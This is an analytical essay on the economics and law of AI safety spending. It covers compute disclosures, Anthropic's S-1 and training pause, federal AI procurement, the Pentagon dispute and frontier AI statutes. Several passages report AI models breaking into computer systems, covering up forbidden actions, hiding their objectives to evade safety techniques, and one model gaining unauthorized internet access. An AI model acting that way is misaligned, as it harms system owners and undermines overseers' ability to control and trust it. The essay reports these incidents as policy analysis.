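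Still, the hiring advantage disappears once every developer adopts the practice, because candidates no longer have a reason to mention it. Something else, such as the law, then has to keep the practice going. One aim in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to make AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law".

### What developers disclose about spending

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The disclosure is useful but covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Computing power is also a poor measure of some safety work. For example, designing a test for weapons-related abilities may take months of experts' time and very little computing.

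The 6% figure can't easily be turned into dollars either. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that total covers more than research, so taking 6% of it would not give the safety budget.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate their computing power. Anthropic also said it planned to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. This monitoring would make the figures more credible, especially if other developers used the same definitions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable figures. There also seems to be no public breakdown of how much of any frontier developer's safety spending protects customers and how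 much protects everyone else.

Some people have counted publications instead. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but the count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site. Commenters also pointed out that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so a developer could double its spending on that research without changing its measured safety share.

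### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document in which a US company describes its business before first selling stock to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to Nolan.

Some of these risks give Anthropic a selfish reason to invest in safety. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could therefore damage Anthropic's own work. The company told investors that it may become less able to measure misalignment, because its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

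Safety can also cost Anthropic revenue. The company warned in the filing that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of its models, could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company has reason to sound profitable to investors and principled to the public, so the S-1 may understate what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and Amodei's essays may overstate it.

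Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but says little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus written for the public. The imbalance is largely because an S-1 is meant to inform investors. Harm to the public matters to investors when it leads to lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation, and a harm that nobody can trace may lead to none of these.

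### Whether customers pay for a safety reputation

Anthropic and some of its observers think safety helps the company sell to businesses. The investment site inter.capital claims, without giving supporting data, that Anthropic's legal structure and steady safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defense and healthcare, where buyers screen suppliers for good governance.

The site says that Claude has between 42% and 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. But companies may simply think Claude writes better code. The site attributes these figures to independent surveys, although they match figures from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

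A fair test would offer the same buyers two equally capable models at the same price, from companies with different safety records. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk helped Anthropic stand out with little downside, but this is also an interpretation that isn't backed by sales data.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough clue to how customers reacted to the four break-ins, which it disclosed that quarter. The disclosure might have put off customers who had chosen Anthropic for safety, but revenue still grew by 45% over three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing and blamed unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI, seasonal demand and problems with how Anthropic retains data. He did not list the break-ins among the causes.

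So customers seem to have cared more about the quality of Claude's work, and perhaps about their own data, than about other people's servers. The evidence is weak, because large customers may take months to switch and OpenAI had incidents of its own. A safety reputation might still matter to a hospital choosing its first supplier. But little evidence suggests that customers would punish a developer for cutting protections that customers don't use themselves.

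### Pauses and promises in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how OpenAI then changed its rules. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

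The pause clearly delayed OpenAI, so it is good evidence that an incident can make a developer spend more on safety. But most of these changes make it harder for a model to escape, the failure OpenAI had just experienced. They do much less to stop a released model from helping a user with a weapon.

Anthropic loosened its rules in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

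In his November essay, Amodei argues that halting AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His case against a halt is a serious argument against one company stopping forever, but a weaker one against a company promising to stop until it has fixed a specific danger. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when a company without one is least likely to pause.

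Yet Anthropic did voluntarily delay its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls it very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

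A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay suggests that this reading was too strong, at least for delays of weeks. Anthropic may still have had commercial motives, because the weights are among its most valuable property and it would want to protect them anyway. It also had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to wait.

The benefit to the public may have been small. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so it could keep finding better methods.

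Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help make later models more capable. If developers kept to this wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. His larger objection is that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China, which no company can provide by itself.

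Besides delaying training, Anthropic took another costly step. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the six-week delay, but its value to outsiders would depend on which safety problems they work on.

### Interpretability research with a faster payoff

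Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term project to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

After Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, the team put much more effort into finding out why. Developers also can't rely as much on reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. Tools that examine a model's internals could catch some of what its written reasoning leaves out.

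This shift fits the idea that companies prefer research that will soon help their own products. But it could also reflect good scientific judgment, since fully explaining a neural network has proved very difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The two teams may have responded to the same commercial pressure, the same disappointing results, or both.

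OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This interest suggests that some interpretability research now has commercial value. The older goal of fully understanding a model might eventually do more for the public, but it has lost some of its corporate support.

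### Whether incidents make outside funding redundant

If developers respond to incidents by spending more on safety, charities and governments may not need to fund as much of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Visible incidents make safety more valuable to developers.
2. Developers then fund safety work until more of it would no longer pay for itself.
3. If a charity funds work that developers would have funded anyway, they cut their own spending.
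4. Work that prevents small incidents also removes warnings that would have led companies and governments to do more.

If all four are right, a donor who pays for research that AI companies already want achieves little and may do harm.

Incidents seem to raise spending, as OpenAI's pause and Lindsey's account both suggest, but it is less clear that customers cause the increase. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after its disclosures, and officials and the press did much more than departing customers to make Microsoft provide its logs for free. Developers may mainly fear regulation, lawsuits or a worse accident. If so, their spending could fall again when governments lose interest, even if customers stay just as worried.

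A developer that responds sensibly to incidents may still neglect dangers that have not produced any. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the developer has a chance to fix the agent's containment before something worse happens. But a biological attack might cause enormous harm the first time, with no smaller incident to prompt better safeguards. Incidents may also become a less reliable guide to danger as models get better at hiding what they do. A developer could then detect fewer problems and spend less on safeguards while the danger was growing.

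Whether outside funding replaces a company's own spending depends on what it buys. Suppose a developer would spend $50 million a year on monitoring its agents, and a foundation pays for a free tool that does $10 million of the same work. As in Tsoy's model, the developer would cut its own spending to $40 million and end up no safer. But the same tool would greatly improve protection for a small developer that could afford only $2 million of monitoring, just as free certificates helped small websites most.

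The foundation's money replaces even less developer spending when it pays for work no developer was going to fund, such as methods for checking whether countries are keeping an AI treaty. Long-term interpretability research may now be closer to this position. But a donor should consider why two experienced teams moved away from it, since a project can lack funding because it isn't working.

The claim that preventing small incidents does harm is the least convincing part of the argument. It holds only if the incidents are serious enough to change policy without doing great damage, and if governments respond well. It also means accepting harm to victims who never agreed to serve as a warning. And not all safety work reduces warnings. Better monitoring can reveal incidents that a developer would have missed, and investigations like those Lindsey describes help the public understand what went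 wrong.

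## US government purchasing of AI

Governments can pay for safety through the products they buy as well as through grants. US officials helped persuade Microsoft to offer customers email logs for free, and a large buyer can go further by refusing to buy from any supplier that lacks a protection. Since 2025, federal agencies have had to include a growing list of requirements in their AI contracts, mostly for protections the agencies want for themselves. But in 2026, the Defense Department ordered Anthropic's models removed from its systems after the company insisted on limits that would mainly protect people outside the department.

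### How one buyer can set a standard for others

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that handles appointments and records. A tool for undoing the assistant's mistakes would cost $2 million to build and almost nothing to run. Private customers would pay only $1.2 million more in total for it, so the company doesn't build it. Then a federal department offers a contract worth $3 million in profit, before the cost of the tool, to any supplier that has one. The company builds the tool and makes $1 million after paying for it. It can also sell the tool to its private customers, and nearly all of their $1.2 million is extra profit.

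A federal contract for a safety tool can also help private customers because the company pays for the tool only once. If the government department instead wanted a person to check every AI answer, private customers would have to pay for their own checkers, and the contract would do little for them. They might also miss out if the company reserved the tool for an expensive government edition, as Microsoft did with its premium logs.

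### Green building rules in California

Private builders seem to have followed city governments' lead in the 2000s, when some California cities began requiring their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard called LEED. The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, certifies buildings that earn enough points for features as cheap as bike racks or as expensive as cleaning up polluted land.

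*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) used data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 to see whether private developers adopted the standard anyway. Cities that pass green rules tend to be richer and greener already, so Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that had a rule with 180 that did not but had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses on the road. They also compared 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one to 291 similar cities that did not border one.

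| | Extra private LEED projects for each year of the rule | Extra accredited professionals for each year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a rule | 2.1 (about 30%) | 9.2 (22%) |
| Neighboring cities | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each percentage is the yearly gain as a share of the average total in the matched cities. Accredited professionals are architects, contractors and others who passed an exam on the standard.

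The result for neighboring cities is more convincing. City officials who like green buildings might also give private green projects faster permits, which would make the purchasing rule look more effective than it was, but they could not do that in neighboring cities. The neighbors' results also held up when Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after a rule began. In the cities with rules, that test still showed growth, but it could have been due to chance.

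Simcoe and Toffel considered three reasons why private developers might have followed:

1. The rules made people aware of the standard. The effect should then have been larger in greener cities, where more tenants would want such buildings, but it wasn't.
2. Government demand made green materials and services cheaper. This should have mattered most in small markets with few suppliers, but the effect was no larger there.
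3. Developers and architects had been waiting for each other. Developers did not want to plan green buildings without experienced architects, and architects did not want to study for the exam without clients.

The third explanation fits best. Each private project led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city, and more professionals nearby led to more private projects. A city that promised to build to the standard gave architects a reason to take the exam, and private developers could then hire them. Simcoe and Toffel point out that these links are necessary for their explanation but don't prove it.

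Private developers also had a financial reason to certify. The extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, and other research found that certified buildings earned 3–5% more in rent. The standard was new, and governments were very large customers for construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result where those conditions don't hold. They measured how widely certification spread, not how much it reduced energy use or pollution.

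For AI, this suggests that government contracts could spread a protection that private customers would value once somebody had developed it, such as a way to undo an agent's mistakes. Contracts are less likely to spread a weapons classifier, because a retailer gets no benefit from it comparable to higher rent and so has little reason to follow the government's example.

### What federal AI contracts require

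The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, has issued three main memos on how agencies use and buy AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) covers use. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and applies to the language models agencies buy.

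| Requirement | What the memos ask for | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies test products before choosing one, where practicable, and contracts let them keep testing afterwards | The agency, and people its decisions affect |
| Documentation | Suppliers provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, and guides for users | The agency |
| Data protection | Suppliers may not train commercial or public AI on nonpublic agency data without consent | The agency, and people in its records |
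| Neutrality | Language models must be truthful and nonpartisan | Agency staff, and people who use government chatbots |
| Incident reporting | Suppliers provide a way for users to complain about biased or untruthful answers | Agency staff |

The testing rules are the most demanding. When an agency runs its own tests, it must use data it has chosen, and the supplier should not have access to that data, so it can't prepare its model for the exact questions. Because the customer does the checking, this also avoids the main weakness of SOC 2 audits. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then, where practicable, ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

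Other customers may not learn much from these tests. OMB says contracts must not stop an agency from sharing the results internally, but it doesn't tell agencies to publish them. A clinic that buys the same model benefits only if the supplier responds by improving the version that everyone uses.

The documentation rules probably have less effect. Model developers typically write an acceptable use policy already, and many publish a summary of each model with its known risks and test scores, so those developers can comply without spending much more. OMB requires the summary but doesn't limit how serious the risks it describes can be.

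Neutrality requirements are more strongly enforced. Under the memo, agencies should make the neutrality terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts. Agencies have to change those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and must do so before extending them.

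An agency that wants more evidence of neutrality can reasonably ask which outputs a model's safety filters block, since a filter could suppress one side of a political argument. Some federal buyers will therefore see filters as a possible source of bias, which gives suppliers a reason to justify each thing they block.

The two purchasing memos are weakest on incident reporting. Neither would require a supplier to tell the agencies using its model that the model had broken into another company's computers during a test. Other security rules might require this, particularly if the incident affected a government system.

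The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a marketplace where agencies buy commercial products, has tried to write a standard AI clause for its contracts. It published a draft in March 2026, then postponed it and extended the comment period, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A revised version in June focused on suppliers that process government data with language models. It also covers intellectual property and ethical AI development, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The clause was still a proposal on July 20, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

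### Which rules protect outsiders

M-25-21 provides the strongest protection for people who are not parties to the contract. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before an agency uses AI to help decide who receives disability benefits, for example, it must test the system and write an assessment of how the system could affect people's privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system must review that assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and keep people responsible for the decisions. An applicant who loses benefits should be able to get a timely human review and appeal, where appropriate. If the agency doesn't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system.

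The applicant neither chose the AI nor paid for it, so these rules address an externality. They bind the agency directly, and M-25-22 extends them to suppliers by requiring contracts to support compliance. To win the work, a supplier may have to develop better testing tools or produce clearer records, which other customers could then use.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, review the waiver every year and normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the officer approves them.

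A larger gap is that the rules cover only what the government does with AI. An agency that uses a model to design a procedure for handling dangerous germs must assess the risks of that use, but not whether the model would help someone else make a weapon. So these contracts give frontier developers very little extra reason to improve the safeguards the wider public depends on.

M-25-21 and M-25-22 don't apply to AI in national security systems, and M-26-04 only encourages agencies to apply its neutrality rules there. Separate policies, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, govern those systems. The general rules' protections for outsiders therefore don't cover some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

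### A software security form that became optional

An earlier federal rule came closer to the example of a supplier paying a fixed cost once. In September 2022, after several serious cyberattacks, OMB told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The government called these statements attestations, but no independent auditor had to confirm them.

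In March 2024, the government released a common secure software attestation form for every agency to use. If a producer could not sign the form, an agency that wanted to keep using the producer's software had to ask OMB for more time, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

OMB ended the requirement on January 23, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security. OMB also said the rule distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware.

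Agencies can still use the form. According to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, they must also keep inventories of their software and hardware and check suppliers' security based on the risks they face. So the government still asks about software security, but it no longer asks every supplier the same questions.

Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, disputes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was much of a burden. He writes that almost any company with a mature security program would meet the underlying standard anyway. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the standard's practices.

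If Lipner is right, the form did little to change careful companies, so its value depended on whether it made careless ones improve. A careless company would have found it easier to make a false statement than to make a secure product. Still, a manager who has to sign such a statement may ask the engineers whether it is true. There is no good public evidence on how often this happened.

Separate rules for each agency could protect some agencies better, since a nuclear laboratory needs more security than a park service. But separate rules can waste money. A supplier with 20 federal customers could once give them all the same form, but may now have to answer 20 sets of questions. Morrison Foerster expects this ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for software companies (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

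The form was compulsory for less than two years. The neutrality memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A supplier deciding whether to spend $2 million on a protection has to consider how long the government will keep asking for it. The investment is less risky if the protection is also useful to private customers.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (which the government now also calls the Department of War) in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A dispute began when the department asked Anthropic to drop those limits.

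Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the main events, based on a later court opinion:

- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **February 24:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk.
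- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for anything the law allowed. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's central argument was that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

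The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The supply chain label went further by restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The courts reached different results. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

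On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk under that law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gave the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that the department had not given Anthropic the required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

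The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### Whether powerful buyers want more safeguards

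Government purchasing won't always fix the underprovision of safeguards, because powerful buyers don't always want more of them, as the Pentagon dispute shows. The department presumably wants models that keep secrets and resist hackers, because it would suffer if they didn't. But Anthropic's limits would mostly have protected people under surveillance or within reach of an autonomous weapon, while restricting what the department could do. The department therefore had a reason to resist them, much as a toxicologist might resent a classifier that keeps refusing legitimate questions.

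The department can reasonably reply that voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither can easily hold a software company to account for the limits it sets on its products. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. If a supplier could object then, its limits might endanger soldiers, who are also not parties to the contract.

However, an "any lawful use" term protects people only as well as the law does. If AI makes a new kind of surveillance cheap before anyone has passed a law against it, the term allows it. Anthropic's limits would matter most in those cases. A person can think elected officials should set the limits and still worry that they haven't yet.

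Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what people could do with a working model, so the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon wants less safety testing or less reliable models. A buyer could demand very thorough testing of an autonomous weapon while rejecting any limit on using it.

The punishment may matter more to other suppliers than to Anthropic. Anthropic's $200 million contract was worth a little over 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label's effect on defense contractors could cost Anthropic more, but it can probably afford the loss. A startup that earns half its revenue from the Pentagon could not, so it would have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the department wanted.

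Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers. But the concern seems fair, because a supplier that can't tell which refusals will lead to exclusion may avoid refusing at all.

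A supplier that loosened its limits for the Pentagon could keep them for ordinary customers. Offering different contract terms to different buyers costs little, and Anthropic had already done so for national security work. A demand to retrain the model itself would be more worrying, because a supplier might save money by selling the retrained version to all its customers.

A clause drafted by the GSA might have given civilian agencies similar power over suppliers' limits. The GSA published the first draft on March 6, the same day the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude. That draft would have taken precedence over a seller's own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Depending on how the GSA applied it, a limit in a supplier's standard terms might not have bound its largest public customers.

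## Safety laws for frontier AI in the European Union and US states

A law can bind every developer in its market, whereas a government contract affects only suppliers that want the government's business. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require the most advanced AI developers to manage some dangers to third parties. These laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work or follow certain procedures, and none of the four sets a measured level of safety that a model must reach.

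### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm, must also test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

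A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

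California's law took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The law requires the most from "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

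New York's RAISE Act copies much of this and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Large developers must file a statement with the office before operating a frontier model in the state, and must share the office's running costs. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 but doesn't require annual independent audits until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

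| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Code signers give it to the Commission, and may publish only a summary | Published | Published, and must go into detail | Published |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
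| Outside checks | Code generally expects independent evaluators | Developer discloses how far it used any | Developer discloses how far it used any | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate maximums for first and later violations |

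The short American deadlines apply to very few events. In California and New York, an escaped model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins of summer 2026 would probably not have qualified unless they involved such deception. The European code is broader and gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

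### Duties to disclose, follow a process or reach a result

A government that wants to stop AI models from helping anyone make a pathogen could impose a disclosure, process or outcome duty. A disclosure duty would require developers to publish how they test for this risk. A process duty would require them to run certain tests before each release and have a senior manager review the results. An outcome duty would require a specific result, for example that a model give useful help with no more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests on a government test.

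The laws in California and New York mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including outside evaluation and the security of unreleased models, but mostly leaves the content to the developer. For example, a company could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

Both laws also require a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises not to release a model until its safeguards pass a certain test, the state can fine it for releasing the model before they pass. The promise then works somewhat like a legal duty to achieve a particular outcome, except that the company chose the outcome.

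The EU relies more on process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signers must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it. They must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This resource requirement is the closest any of the four laws comes to regulating safety investment directly. But the code doesn't quantify "appropriate", so a developer that uses 6% of its research computing for safety can't tell from the code whether that is enough.

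The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised. Under the code, signers should release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. The Commission could challenge weak criteria, so it has more power over a framework's content than California's attorney general does.

Lawmakers have good reason not to require specific safety outcomes yet. An official can check in an afternoon whether a company has published a document, but nobody can reliably measure how much a model would help an attacker. Without such a measure, developers could meet a numerical standard while the danger remained.

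Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. These audits could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but they will be much less useful if auditors check only whether the company followed it, because a company with a weak framework could easily pass. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the incentives that weaken SOC 2 audits may also weaken these.

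### Which neglected protections the laws cover

The American laws focus on harms that customers have little reason to pay to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The required frameworks cover weapons classifiers, tests for dangerous abilities and protection against model theft. They also cover the dangers of a developer's internal use of a model, which customers would seldom notice.

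Smaller harms fall outside this definition even when their total is large. If AI agents stole $500 from each of four million people in unrelated frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. California and New York also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so their laws wouldn't restore the limits Anthropic wanted to put on the Pentagon.

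The European Commission's list of systemic risks is longer. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to consider whether its model could mislead voters, even if nobody would die as a result.

None of the four laws does much about the gaps in cheaper products. California requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to report how well its safeguards work in each, so a developer could list Burmese without testing any harmful requests in it. The laws also don't fund maintenance of shared code or interpretability research, and they don't require tools for undoing an agent's mistakes. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require security by design in hardware and software by the end of 2027 (European Commission (2026)), which may help with some ordinary security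 problems.

### Whether the fines would deter a developer

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover has promised to test each model for a month before release. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the developer expects a month's delay to cost it $200 million in profit. It thinks a regulator would have a 20% chance of finding out if it skipped the tests. These figures are invented, but a large developer could face costs on this scale.

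The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the developer cares only about profit, it will skip the tests unless the expected fine exceeds $200 million.

| Fine | Amount | Expected fine at a 20% chance | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
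| EU, the full 3% | $1.2 billion | $240 million | About 17% |
| EU, one fortieth of the maximum | $30 million | $6 million | Even certainty is not enough |

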